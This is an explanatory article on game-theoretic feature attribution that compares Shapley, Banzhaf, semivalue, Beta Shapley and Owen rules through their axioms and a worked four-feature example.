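# Banzhaf values, semivalues and Owen values as alternatives to Shapley feature attribution

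## What does a Shapley attribution demand, and which demands can be relaxed?

A feature attribution divides a machine-learning model's prediction for one input among that input's features. If a lender's model gives an applicant a risk score, the attribution assigns each feature, such as income, existing debt or length of employment, a number for its share of the score. The best-known method is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a rule for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with an early use of it on single predictions, before Lundberg and Lee's SHAP method of 2017 popularized it.

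Feature attribution methods disagree, and it is hard to test them against each other because the true share of a feature, such as income in a credit score, is unknown. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna's group of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The Shapley value owes much of its standing to a theorem that avoids the need for this ground truth. The theorem proves that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions (axioms), each of which looks reasonable by itself. Relaxing one of them allows other rules. The Banzhaf value and the wider family of semivalues come from dropping the condition that the scores sum to the prediction. Owen values come from taking a grouping of the features into account.

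### Features as players

A cooperative game has a set of players and a function that assigns a number to every subset of them. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees work that day. In feature attribution, the players are the features. N is the set of all n features, and any subset S of N is a coalition. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known and the analyst masks or averages out the rest. So v(N) is the ordinary prediction, and v(∅) is the output with no features known.

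A trained model needs a value for every input, so someone has to decide what to substitute for an absent feature. One option is a fixed reference value, such as zero. Another is to average the model's output over values of the missing features drawn from the data, regardless of the known features (the marginal version). A third is to average only over data that match the known features (the conditional version). These choices can change the scores substantially. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) considered a model that recommends hiring a furniture mover if and only if the applicant is male, ignoring lifting ability. For a man who lifts well, the conditional version gives sex and lifting 0.05 each, because every good lifter in their data is male. The marginal version gives sex 0.10 and lifting zero. Both sets of scores are exact Shapley values. In *Beyond Shapley Values*,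 Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) therefore separate the choice of value function v from the choice of rule that turns v into scores, and they warn that no rule can make up for a badly chosen v.

In a small example with a simple value function, a model has four binary features. It adds 24 to its output when features 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and 7 when feature 4 is present. The input to explain has all four features, and masking a feature sets it to 0, so the full prediction is v(N) = 31 and the baseline is v(∅) = 0. Of the sixteen coalitions, seven have value 0, seven contain feature 4 but not all of features 1, 2 and 3 and have value 7, {1, 2, 3} has value 24, and N has value 31.

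### The Shapley formula

The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S that lacks it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the amount by which the output changes when i also becomes known. Feature 4 adds 7 to every coalition. Feature 1 adds 24 to {2, 3} and to {2, 3, 4}, and nothing to the other six coalitions it could join. With n features, each feature has 2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal contributions, which an attribution rule must reduce to one number.

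Shapley's rule takes a weighted average:

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ), summed over all coalitions S without i.

The factorials give each coalition size, from 0 to n − 1, the same total weight of 1/n, split equally among the coalitions of that size. With four features, the empty coalition has weight 1/4, each of the three single-feature coalitions 1/12, each of the three pairs 1/12, and the one triple 1/4. Feature 1 adds 24 only to the pair {2, 3} and the triple {2, 3, 4}, so it scores 24 × 1/12 + 24 × 1/4 = 8. The same calculation gives 8 for features 2 and 3. Feature 4 adds 7 to every coalition, and the weights sum to one, so it scores 7.

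The same scores come out of a different procedure. Reveal the features one at a time in random order, credit each with the change in output at the moment of its arrival, and average over all n! orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ ( v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ) ), summed over all orders, where Pᵢ is the set of features that come before i.

Hart's *Classical Cooperative Theory II* describes the players as entering a room one by one. Shapley's *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) calls the value a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In the example, feature 1 adds 24 only when it enters after both 2 and 3. That happens in 8 of the 24 orders, so its average contribution is again 8.

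A counting argument shows that the two forms are equal. If the members of a fixed coalition S come first, followed by i and then the remaining features, there are |S|! ways to order the members of S and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to order the remaining features. Dividing the product of these counts by n!, the total number of orders, gives the weight in the first formula. The weight is therefore the probability that exactly the members of S precede i in a random order. The coalition form makes it easier to compare Shapley with rules that weight the coalitions differently. The order form is useful for estimation because one can draw a few hundred random orders instead of computing all 2ⁿ values of v, which an exact calculation requires (more than a million at twenty features).

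### Four axioms and what they govern

The first axiom, efficiency, requires the scores to sum to v(N) − v(∅). In the example, 8 + 8 + 8 + 7 = 31, so the scores account for the whole prediction. The order form shows why Shapley's rule always satisfies efficiency. Within any single order, the output goes from v(∅) to v(N), so its successive changes sum to v(N) − v(∅).

Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them. Features 1, 2 and 3 are interchangeable in this sense. The null player axiom gives a score of zero to any feature whose marginal contributions are all zero. Linearity concerns sums of value functions. If a prediction is the sum of the outputs of two decision trees, and the analyst masks features in the same way for both, a feature's score for the sum must equal its score for the first tree plus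 its score for the second. (Scaling works the same way: double v, and every score doubles.)

Shapley proved that only his rule satisfies all of these axioms. Texts differ in how many they count. Hart notes that the 1953 paper folded the null player condition into efficiency, so the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists three. Hart also reports Young's 1985 proof that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and one other condition, that a feature's score depends only on its own marginal contributions. Rules that use the marginal contributions but weight them differently, as all the rules in the Banzhaf family do, must therefore fail efficiency or symmetry in some cases.

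All four axioms are conditions on how scores follow from v. They do not refer to the model, which is easy to forget when reading a claim that some method is "the only fair one". In Merrick and Taly's hiring example, the model ignores the lifting feature, yet under the conditional version lifting is not a null player in v. Knowing that an applicant lifts well raises the expected output because it reveals that he is a man, so lifting gets a score of 0.05. Similarly, two inputs that the model treats identically need not be symmetric in v. When Merrick and Taly tried a model that hires only applicants who are both male and good lifters, the marginal version gave sex 0.05 and lifting 0.45, since men are common in the data and good lifters less so.

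Il Idrissi and colleagues conclude from this that the axioms do little to justify using Shapley values in machine learning. They would insist only on efficiency, because it ties the scores to the quantity the analyst set out to explain. The first point seems right, since proving that only one rule for summarising v satisfies the axioms doesn't show that v was worth summarising. Insisting on efficiency is more contestable. Semivalues do not require it, and someone who only wants to know which five features matter most has no obvious use for scores that add up to the correct total.

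### Dividends

There is a third way to arrive at the Shapley value, and it makes the later comparisons much easier. Any value function breaks up into pieces, one for each set of features, where the piece belonging to a set A is the part of v due to the members of A acting together and to none of its smaller subsets. Game theorists call this piece the Harsanyi dividend of A; mathematicians know the same number as a Möbius coefficient. The calculation works upwards from small sets. The dividend of a single feature is v({i}) − v(∅). The dividend of a pair is what remains of v({i, j}) after subtracting v(∅) and the dividends of i and j, and so on for larger sets. Written out in one line,

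d(A) = Σ (−1)^(|A| − |B|) v(B), summed over all subsets B of A.

The value v(S) equals v(∅) plus the dividends of all nonempty subsets of S, so v(∅) and the dividends together determine the whole game. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) states the same fact in terms of unanimity games, which have value 1 when every member of some set A is present and 0 otherwise. Every game with v(∅) = 0 can be written as a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, and the weights are the dividends.

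Only two dividends in the running example are nonzero. Features 1, 2 and 3 have no value alone or in pairs, so the dividend of {1, 2, 3} is its full value, 24. Feature 4 has a dividend of 7 by itself. The pair {1, 4} also has value 7, so subtracting feature 4's dividend leaves a dividend of 0. The dividend of the full set is 31 − 24 − 7 = 0.

Dividends can be negative when features overlap. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which three players score 7, 11 and 14 alone. The first player scores 18 with the second and 21 with the third, which are the sums of their individual scores, so neither pair has an interaction. The second and third together score 23, two less than their sum, and all three score only 25. The dividends are therefore 7, 11 and 14 for the single players, −2 for the pair {2, 3}, and −5 for the trio.

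The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its set:

φᵢ = Σ d(A) / |A|, summed over all sets A that contain i.

In the game of Rozemberczki and colleagues, the first player gets 7 − 5/3 = 16/3, which matches the 32/6 they obtain by listing all six orders. In the running example, features 1, 2 and 3 each get 24/3 = 8, and feature 4 keeps its 7.

In this example, linearity allows the analyst to treat the 24 and the 7 separately and add the results. The null player axiom gives feature 4 no share of the 24 and the other three features no share of the 7. Efficiency requires features 1, 2 and 3 to receive exactly 24 in total, and symmetry requires them to share it equally.

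The dividends can be split in other ways, and the result stays efficient as long as the shares of each dividend sum to one. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) describes the proportional Shapley value, which divides a dividend in proportion to each member's value alone. Unlike an equal split, this rule is sometimes undefined. In the running example, features 1, 2 and 3 each have a value of zero alone, so the proportions are 0/0.

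### What the alternatives relax

A semivalue is a weighted average of a feature's marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on coalition size. The Banzhaf value, the simplest case, gives every coalition the same weight. Semivalues still treat features 1, 2 and 3 alike and give nothing to a null player, but the three features' attributions no longer have to sum to 24.

The Owen value also takes a grouping of the features as input, and averages each feature's contributions only over orders in which the members of each group appear consecutively. It still satisfies efficiency, because the contributions in every order add up to the whole prediction. Symmetry holds between features in the same group, and groups that contribute equally receive equal totals. But symmetry can fail between features in different groups. For example, if features 1 and 2 form a group and feature 3 is outside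 it, features 1 and 3 may receive different scores even though the model treats them identically.

In *Dimensions of Power*, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) checked these rules against efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom. The Banzhaf value fails only efficiency, and the Owen value fails only symmetry. All the rules are linear because each is a fixed weighted average of marginal contributions.

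| Rule | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | required | required for all features | required | required |
| Semivalues, including the Banzhaf value | not required | required for all features | required | required |
| Owen values | required | required only within groups and between groups | required | required |

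## Which attribution rules remain if scores need not sum to the prediction?

Efficiency, the requirement that values sum to the total, is natural when dividing a fixed amount, such as a profit among partners. But game theorists also use values to estimate what a position in a game is worth to the player who holds it, and the case for efficiency is weaker there. In his 1988 chapter *Probabilistic values for games*, Robert Weber points out that players may assess their own prospects from private information, so there is no reason to expect their assessments to add up to the total payoff. Feature attribution is used both to break a prediction into parts and to rank features, and only the first use calls for efficiency.

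Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, worked out exactly which rules remain once efficiency goes. Simply deleting it from Shapley's axioms would let in too much. Twice the Shapley value would qualify, and so would rules that count some marginal contributions negatively. They therefore keep linearity and symmetry and add two conditions that the Shapley value also meets:

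- Positivity (they call it monotonicity): if adding a feature to a coalition never lowers the output, no feature may have a negative score.
- The dummy axiom: a feature that adds the same amount to every coalition must score exactly that amount. The null player axiom is the special case where the amount is zero.

The dummy axiom fixes the scale of the scores. Feature 4 in the running example adds 7 to every coalition, so it must score 7. A rule that doubled every Shapley score would give it 14 and violate the axiom. Dubey and colleagues impose the axiom only on games in which every player is a dummy, but linearity and positivity then imply it for all other games. A semivalue is any rule that meets all four conditions.

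One could instead give up the null player axiom and keep efficiency. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (Feys, 2026) describes a family of such rules, the egalitarian Shapley values, which mix the Shapley value with an equal split of the total. This may suit a society that wants to guarantee everyone a minimum, but it is awkward for explaining a model. If the equal split had a weight of 10%, a fifth feature that the model ignores would score 0.62 out of the 31.

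### Size weights

For a fixed number n of features, Dubey and colleagues prove that the semivalues are exactly the rules of the form

ψᵢ = Σ ( q_|S| / C(n − 1, |S|) ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ), summed over all coalitions S without i.

Here C(n − 1, k) is the number of coalitions of size k that feature i could join, and q₀, q₁, …, qₙ₋₁ are non-negative numbers that sum to one. The size weight q_k is the total weight on coalitions of size k, split equally among them. Any choice of size weights gives a semivalue, and setting every q_k to 1/n gives the Shapley value.

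*WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) writes the same formula in two steps, which makes it easier to calculate by hand. The first step averages a feature's marginal contributions separately for each coalition size, and the second takes the weighted mean of those averages. In the running example, feature 1 averages 24/3 = 8 over the three pairs it could join, 24 over the one triple, and zero at the smaller sizes. A semivalue therefore gives it 8q₂ + 24q₃. With Shapley's weights of 1/4, that is 2 + 6 = 8, as before. Feature 4 averages 7 at every size, so it scores 7 whatever the weights.

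Putting all the weight on the largest coalition, q₃ = 1, gives the leave-one-out score, v(N) minus v(N without i), which is how much the prediction changes when feature i is removed. The scores are 24, 24, 24 and 7. Putting all the weight on the empty coalition, q₀ = 1, scores each feature by what it adds on its own, which gives 0, 0, 0 and 7.

The weights can't be negative. To see why, let v be 1 when more than k features are present and 0 otherwise. A feature changes v only when it joins exactly k others, so its score is q_k, the total weight on coalitions of that size. Adding features never lowers v, so positivity requires q_k ≥ 0. The weights must also sum to one. If a feature adds 7 to every coalition it joins, its score is 7 times the sum of the weights, and the dummy axiom requires that score to be 7.

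No other kind of rule qualifies. As with the Shapley value, linearity, symmetry and the null player axiom force a rule to give each member of a set the same share of that set's dividend. Without efficiency, this share can be any size, but by symmetry it can depend only on how many members the set has. A rule is therefore determined by n numbers, one for each set size, and the n size weights can be chosen to produce any values for them.

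Dropping symmetry as well gives Weber's probabilistic values. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines them as giving each feature its own weights, which may depend on the coalition's members as well as its size.

### One rule for any number of features

Size weights that look sensible for four features may have no counterpart for five. Suppose an analyst puts all the weight on pairs, q₂ = 1, so that feature 1 scores 8, and then adds a fifth feature that the model ignores. Feature 1 can now join six pairs instead of three, but {2, 3} is still the only pair where it makes a difference, so its score falls to 24/6 = 4 even though the model has not changed.

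Choosing new weights for the five-feature case doesn't solve this. Each coalition S that feature 1 could join before now corresponds to two coalitions, S and S plus the ignored feature, and feature 1 makes the same marginal contribution to both. To keep every score unchanged, the old weight on S must equal the sum of the two new weights. The pairs-only rule gives single features and triples zero weight, so the new weights for coalitions of one, two, three and four features must all be zero. But the old weight on a pair is the sum of the new weights for sizes two and three, so it would also be zero, which contradicts q₂ = 1.

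Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, state the missing requirement as a consistency axiom: if a new player adds a constant amount to every coalition, it scores that amount and everyone else's score stays the same. Dubey and colleagues build the requirement in by defining a semivalue on all finite games at once, with players from an infinite supply. Their main theorem matches each such rule with exactly one probability measure μ on the interval [0, 1], through

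q_k = C(n − 1, k) ∫ tᵏ (1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ dμ(t).

The expression multiplying dμ, times the binomial coefficient, is the probability of k successes in n − 1 independent trials that each succeed with probability t. The semivalue of feature i is therefore the expected amount that i adds to a random coalition, which is formed by drawing t from μ and then including each of the other features independently with probability t.

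One of the two proofs derives the independent draws from de Finetti's theorem. Whether each other feature belongs to the random coalition is a yes/no variable. Symmetry makes the order of these variables irrelevant, and consistency across all n makes the sequence infinite. By the theorem, any infinite sequence of yes/no variables whose order doesn't matter has the same distribution as flips of a coin whose bias was first drawn at random. The measure μ is the distribution of that bias.

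If μ puts all its mass on a single number p, the semivalue is the weighted Banzhaf value, in which every other feature is present independently with probability p. At p = 1/2, all coalitions are equally likely, and this gives the ordinary Banzhaf value. Leave-one-out is the limiting case p = 1. Every semivalue that is consistent across n is an average of weighted Banzhaf values, with p distributed according to μ.

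The Shapley value corresponds to the uniform measure. If each feature arrives at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1, the features arrive in a random order. When a feature arrives at time t, each of the others has already arrived with probability t. Other semivalues use the same arrivals but give some arrival times more weight than others.

### The share of a dividend

The probabilistic reading also shows how a semivalue splits a dividend. Take a set A of s features that contains i. Feature i adds the dividend of A to a coalition exactly when the other s − 1 members are already present, which for a given t has probability tˢ⁻¹. Averaging over μ gives each member the share

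c_s = ∫ tˢ⁻¹ dμ(t),

and the score of feature i is Σ c_|A| d(A), summed over all sets A that contain i. The share c_s is the (s − 1)th moment of μ. For the weighted Banzhaf value it is pˢ⁻¹, for leave-one-out it is 1 at every size, and for the Shapley value it is 1/s. A single feature's own dividend always has share c₁ = 1, as the dummy axiom requires.

When μ is unavailable because the size weights hold for one n only, the share is the probability that a random coalition contains s − 1 given features. Fried (2026), in *What Semivalues Cannot See*, writes it as a sum, which in the present notation is

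c_s = Σ q_k · C(n − s, k − s + 1) / C(n − 1, k), summed over k from s − 1 to n − 1.

He also proves that the size weights and the shares c₁, …, cₙ determine each other, so an analyst can specify a semivalue with either set.

Efficiency singles out Shapley because it fixes every share c_s. A dividend of size s gives each of its s members a share c_s, so it adds s · c_s times its own amount to the total of the scores. Efficiency must hold for every value function, including those with only one nonzero dividend, so s · c_s must equal 1 and c_s must be 1/s. These shares are the moments of the uniform distribution on [0, 1], and no other distribution on [0, 1] has the same moments. For a fixed n, Fried's correspondence between shares and weights leads to the same result, since only q_k = 1/n gives c_s = 1/s at every size.

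The running example has a dividend of 24 for features 1, 2 and 3 together and a dividend of 7 for feature 4 alone. Every semivalue therefore gives features 1, 2 and 3 a score of 24c₃ each and feature 4 a score of 7.

| Rule | Measure μ | Share c_s | Features 1, 2, 3 (each) | Feature 4 | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | uniform on [0, 1] | 1/s | 8 | 7 | 31 |
| Weighted Banzhaf | all mass at p | pˢ⁻¹ | 24p² | 7 | 72p² + 7 |
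| Banzhaf | all mass at 1/2 | 1/2ˢ⁻¹ | 6 | 7 | 25 |
| Leave-one-out | all mass at 1 | 1 | 24 | 7 | 79 |

The ranking of features depends on the attribution rule. The weighted Banzhaf value ranks feature 4 first when 24p² is below 7 and features 1 to 3 first when it is above, so the ranking switches at p = √(7/24), or about 0.54. The Banzhaf value uses p = 0.5, just below the switch, and so ranks feature 4 first. The Shapley value ranks features 1 to 3 first because its share for a triple is 1/3. It is not a weighted Banzhaf value for any p, since matching its share for pairs takes p = 0.5 and matching its share for triples takes p of about 0.58. Two analysts could therefore name different features as the most important for the same prediction, one using exact Shapley values and the other exact Banzhaf values.

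Neither rule is wrong. Feature 4 contributes 7 whatever other features the analyst knows. Feature 1 contributes more, but only when features 2 and 3 are also known, and the two rules make different assumptions about how often that happens. If features go missing independently at a known rate, that rate suggests a value for p. Otherwise, the choice of p needs some other justification.

Given the other axioms, efficiency fixes how quickly a feature's share falls as the set it belongs to grows, and in the example this decides which feature ranks first. The usual defence of dropping efficiency rests on the fact that a ranking doesn't need a particular total. Kwon and Zou argue that the axiom is inessential because multiplying all scores by the same positive constant leaves their order unchanged. Li and colleagues report that people who care only about rankings often regard it as a redundant normalisation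 step. This argument shows that someone interested in rankings is free to leave Shapley's weights, but it gives no reason to prefer another set.

Rescaling also cannot turn another semivalue into an efficient one. The leave-one-out scores sum to 79 because features 1 to 3 each get full credit for the same 24. Multiplying all the scores by 31/79 makes them sum to 31 and keeps their order, but feature 4 then scores 2.75 even though it adds 7 to every coalition, which violates the dummy axiom.

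### Beta Shapley values

The weighted Banzhaf family concentrates on coalitions of about one size when n is large, since about a fraction p of the other features will be present. Beta Shapley values, which Kwon and Zou introduced for valuing training data, spread the weight more widely. Their measure μ is a beta distribution, with density proportional to tᵝ⁻¹(1 − t)ᵅ⁻¹ and with α and β at least 1. Setting both to 1 gives the uniform density and so the Shapley value. Raising β moves weight towards large coalitions, and raising α moves it towards small ones. The share of a pair is β/(α + β), and the share of a triple is

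c₃ = β(β + 1) / ( (α + β)(α + β + 1) ).

The order of the two parameters is easy to get wrong. Li and colleagues write Beta(α, β) with β attached to t and α to 1 − t, as here, whereas the standard beta distribution in statistics attaches the first parameter to t. In the running example, Beta(4, 1) in their order gives c₃ = 1/15, so features 1 to 3 score 1.6 each and feature 4 is well ahead. In the standard order, Beta(4, 1) gives c₃ = 2/3, so features 1 to 3 score 16 each and feature 4 is well behind. Anyone copying parameter settings from a paper or software package should check which end of the interval gets the weight.

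Kwon and Zou also use beta distributions to generate candidate weights for WeightedSHAP, which picks among them by how well the resulting ranking performs.

### What every semivalue leaves out

Fried's paper proves that, with four or more features, even all the semivalues together do not determine the value function. Each semivalue uses the same share c_s for every dividend of size s, so the score of feature i depends only on the total, for each size, of the dividends that include i. Semivalues differ only in how they weight these totals, so two value functions with the same totals for every feature and size get the same scores under every semivalue.

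Two models can have the same scores but different outputs when only some features are present. Suppose the model in the running example also adds 5 when features 1 and 2 are both present and 5 when 3 and 4 are, and subtracts 5 when 1 and 3 are both present and 5 when 2 and 4 are. Each feature belongs to one pair with an effect of +5 and one with an effect of −5, so its pair effects still total zero. With all four features present, the extra terms cancel and the prediction is still 31. The Shapley scores are still 8, 8, 8 and 7, and the Banzhaf, leave-one-out and Beta Shapley scores don't change either. But the outputs for some pairs do change, which matters to someone deciding which two features to collect. Features 3 and 4 alone now produce 12 instead of 7, and features 1 and 3 alone produce −5 instead of 0.

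The totals leave out some of the information in the value function. There are n totals for each size from 1 to n − 1, but only one for size n, because every feature belongs to the full set. This gives n² − n + 1 numbers, while a complete description of the value function takes 2ⁿ − 1 dividends.

| Features | Numbers that all semivalues together reveal | Numbers in the value function |
|---|---|---|
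| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 13 | 15 |
| 10 | 91 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 381 | 1,048,575 |

Fried credits the results on the existence and size of this gap to earlier work, including Kleinberg and Weiss (1985) and Amer, Derks and Giménez (2003). His own contributions include the description in terms of dividends and an analysis of when the gap matters. A value function that consists only of hidden effects must be unusual, for instance in that some features lower its output. But hidden effects can also be added to a regular function. Fried takes v(S) = |S|², where each additional feature adds more than the last, and adds a pattern of four pair effects like the one above. This leaves all the semivalues unchanged, and as long as each effect is smaller than 2, a feature still adds more to larger coalitions than to the smaller ones inside them.

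Fried also enumerated all 7,579 non-constant yes/no rules on five players in which adding a player never turns a yes into a no. Of these, 2,524 have the same scores under every semivalue as at least one other rule. The full set includes 3,285 weighted votes, in which each player has a fixed weight and the answer is yes when the total weight of the players present exceeds a threshold. None of these weighted votes is among the 2,524, and Fried conjectures that weighted votes never share their scores with another rule.

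There are two ways to recover the missing information. One is to score sets of features as well as single features, using interaction indices, which measure what the features in a set add jointly. Fried shows that indices for sets of up to d features recover everything when there are at most 2d + 1 features. Pairs are enough for five features, but twenty features would need indices for sets of up to ten. The other way is to drop symmetry. The weighted Shapley values divide each dividend in proportion to fixed positive weights on the features. Each one is efficient, yet the scores from all possible weightings together determine the value function completely. The loss therefore comes from treating all features alike, not from giving up efficiency.

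Fried goes further and suggests that feature attribution is an area where semivalues miss most of what matters. As evidence, he measures the fraction of a game's squared length that lies in the part semivalues can recover. With ten players, this fraction is between 0.90 and 1.00 for textbook problems such as sharing airport costs or dividing a bankrupt estate, but averages 0.089 for random games. He did not measure it for any trained models. A random game gives each coalition an unrelated value, whereas a model's output often changes little when one feature is added or removed, so the random average may be a poor guide to real predictions.

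## What does the Banzhaf value measure, and what does it lose?

The Banzhaf value of feature i is the plain average of the amounts it adds to the 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions it can join:

bᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ), summed over all coalitions S without i.

In the running example, features 1 to 3 score 48/8 = 6 each and feature 4 scores 7.

### From swing votes to coin flips

The Banzhaf value began as a measure of voting power. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, proposed it in 1946, and John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, arrived at it independently in 1965. In a yes/no vote, v(S) is 1 if the members of S have enough votes to pass a motion and 0 if they don't. So a member's marginal contribution is 1 when joining S turns a defeat into a win. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) therefore interprets the Banzhaf value as the probability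 that a member has the swing vote.

Suppose a motion needs 9 of 11 votes, and six members hold 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1. For each member, the other five can split in 32 ways. A member with three votes has the swing vote in 8 of them, the member with two votes in 6, and a member with one vote in 2. The member with two votes therefore has three times the power of a member with one.

The Banzhaf value of feature i is the expected change in the model's output when feature i becomes known, if a separate fair coin flip decides whether each other feature is known. Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, find this more intuitive than the Shapley value. They also describe it as the probability that the prediction changes, which is true only for yes/no outputs that the feature can move in only one direction. In the example, feature 1 changes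 the output with probability 1/4, but its Banzhaf value is 6.

Both the Shapley and Banzhaf values average a feature's contribution over random sets of the other features, where each feature is included independently with probability p. The Shapley value draws p uniformly between 0 and 1 for each set, while the Banzhaf value fixes it at 1/2. One objection to the Shapley value is that its weights come from counting the orders in which features arrive, although the description "man, 40" means the same as "40, man". But drawing p uniformly gives the same weights without involving any order.

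Fixing the bias at 1/2 matters more when a model has many features. With 20 features, about 94% of the coalitions that a feature can join contain between 6 and 13 of the other 19. Banzhaf weights all coalitions equally, so those sizes get about 94% of its weight, compared with 40% under Shapley. The coalition with all 19 other features known is the closest to the actual prediction, and it gets a weight of 1/20 under Shapley and 1/524,288 under Banzhaf. Banzhaf scores for a large model therefore mostly describe its behaviour on inputs with about half the features masked, which may not resemble its training data.

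### Where the missing 6 went

The Banzhaf scores in the example sum to 25, which is 6 less than the prediction of 31. The gap comes from the dividend of 24 that features 1, 2 and 3 produce together. Each of them gets a quarter of it, so together they receive only 18 of the 24.

The Banzhaf value gives the s members of a set a combined fraction s/2ˢ⁻¹ of its dividend. This is 100% for single features and pairs, 75% for triples, 50% for sets of four, and about 2% for sets of ten. Shapley and Banzhaf scores can therefore differ only when three or more features interact. For example, Gevaert and Saeys use a game in which three players have values of 1, 2 and 4 alone, and the only interaction adds 1 when players 2 and 3 are both present. Both methods give the players scores of 1, 2.5 and 4.5.

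Banzhaf scores can also sum to more than the players produce together. In the game of Rozemberczki and colleagues, the three players together produce 25, but their scores sum to 26.25. This is because the trio has a dividend of −5, and the Banzhaf value assigns only 3.75 of that loss.

### Axioms in place of efficiency

In 1979 Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley characterised the Banzhaf value with a total-power axiom. It requires the scores to sum to the total of all marginal contributions, over all features and coalitions, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. In the example, the marginal contributions total 48 for each of features 1 to 3 and 56 for feature 4, so the scores must sum to (3 × 48 + 56)/8 = 25. Together with the null player axiom, symmetry and linearity, the total-power axiom determines the Banzhaf scores, just as efficiency does for Shapley's. But it is a weak argument for the Banzhaf value, because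 it is just the Banzhaf formula added up over the features, and someone who doubts that all coalitions deserve equal weight has no reason to accept it.

Ehud Lehrer in 1988 and Andrzej Nowak in 1997 characterised the Banzhaf value using a more informative condition, 2-efficiency. It requires that when two features are merged into one, so that both are known or both are masked, the merged feature scores the sum of their separate scores. In the example, merging features 1 and 2 leaves a dividend of 24 for the merged feature and feature 3. Banzhaf and Shapley both split this equally, giving the merged feature 12. Before the merge, features 1 and 2 scored 6 each under Banzhaf, which adds up to 12, but 8 each under Shapley, which adds up to 16.

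If a coalition S contains neither i nor j, the analyst can add the pair in either order. Averaging the two orders shows that the pair's contribution to S is half the sum of i's contributions to S and to S ∪ {j}, plus half the sum of j's contributions to S and to S ∪ {i}. As S runs over all the coalitions without the pair, i's terms cover each coalition without i exactly once, and j's terms cover each coalition without j exactly once. The Banzhaf value weights these coalitions equally, so the pair's average contribution is bᵢ + bⱼ.

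The Banzhaf value is the only semivalue with this property. Merging two members of a set of size s leaves a set of size s − 1. The two members together received 2cₛ of the set's dividend, and the merged feature receives c₍ₛ₋₁₎. The property requires these amounts to be equal, so the share must halve each time the set grows by one. Since a single feature keeps its whole dividend, the share must be 1/2ˢ⁻¹, which is the Banzhaf share.

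This is useful when the number of columns depends on an arbitrary choice about how to store the data. A location might be stored as one feature or as two, latitude and longitude, and its total Banzhaf score is the same either way. Under Shapley, splitting one feature into two can increase its total and lower the scores of the other features.

However, this guarantee covers only the merged pair's score. Other features' scores can change. For example, merging features 1 and 2 raises feature 3's Banzhaf score from 6 to 12, which moves it ahead of feature 4. The guarantee also fails when three features are merged at once. Features 1, 2 and 3 score 18 in total when separate, but merging them produces a single feature that adds 24 to every coalition and so scores 24. Merging them in two steps also gives 24, but this doesn't violate 2-efficiency because feature 3's score has already risen to 12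 by the second step.

Merging k members of a set produces a single member with 2ᵏ⁻¹ times the share each had before. This equals their combined share only when k is 1 or 2, so merging five yes/no columns that encode one category may not preserve their total score. Naudot and colleagues warn more generally that a different grouping creates a different game, so scores from different groupings are not directly comparable.

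### The slopes of a linear fit

Banzhaf values also solve a regression problem. They are the slopes of the linear function closest to a given v when squared errors count equally over all 2ⁿ coalitions. Hammer and Holzman studied this approximation in the 1990s in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory*.

To prove this, let xᵢ be 1 if feature i is in the coalition and 0 if not. Feature i is in half of all coalitions, and every other feature is in exactly half of those. The predictors are therefore uncorrelated, and the slope for feature i is the average output with i minus the average output without it. For feature 1 these averages are 9.5 and 3.5, so the slope is 6. Marichal and Mathonet (2010) point out in *Symmetric approximations of pseudo-Boolean functions with applications to influence indexes* that this difference is the Banzhaf value. Every coalition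 with i can be paired with the same coalition without i, so the difference equals the average change in output from adding i.

The best fit in the example is

−6 + 6x₁ + 6x₂ + 6x₃ + 7x₄.

The linear fit rises by 25, from −6 with no features to 19 with all four, while the model's output rises by 31, from 0 to 31. The fit need not match the model's output at either end, so its slopes need not sum to the prediction. It explains 52% of the variance of v across the sixteen coalitions, and the interaction of features 1, 2 and 3 accounts for the rest.

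*Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) proves the same equivalence and describes its formulation as new, on the grounds that Hammer and Holzman's version covered only yes/no functions that never fall when a feature is added. This seems mistaken, because Hammer and Holzman's abstract defines the functions they approximate as real-valued. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2012) also presents the property as holding for any cooperative game.

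The Shapley value comes from a different fit, the one behind the Kernel SHAP estimator. It must match v exactly at the empty coalition and at N, and it weights each coalition of size k in between by

(n − 1) / ( C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ).

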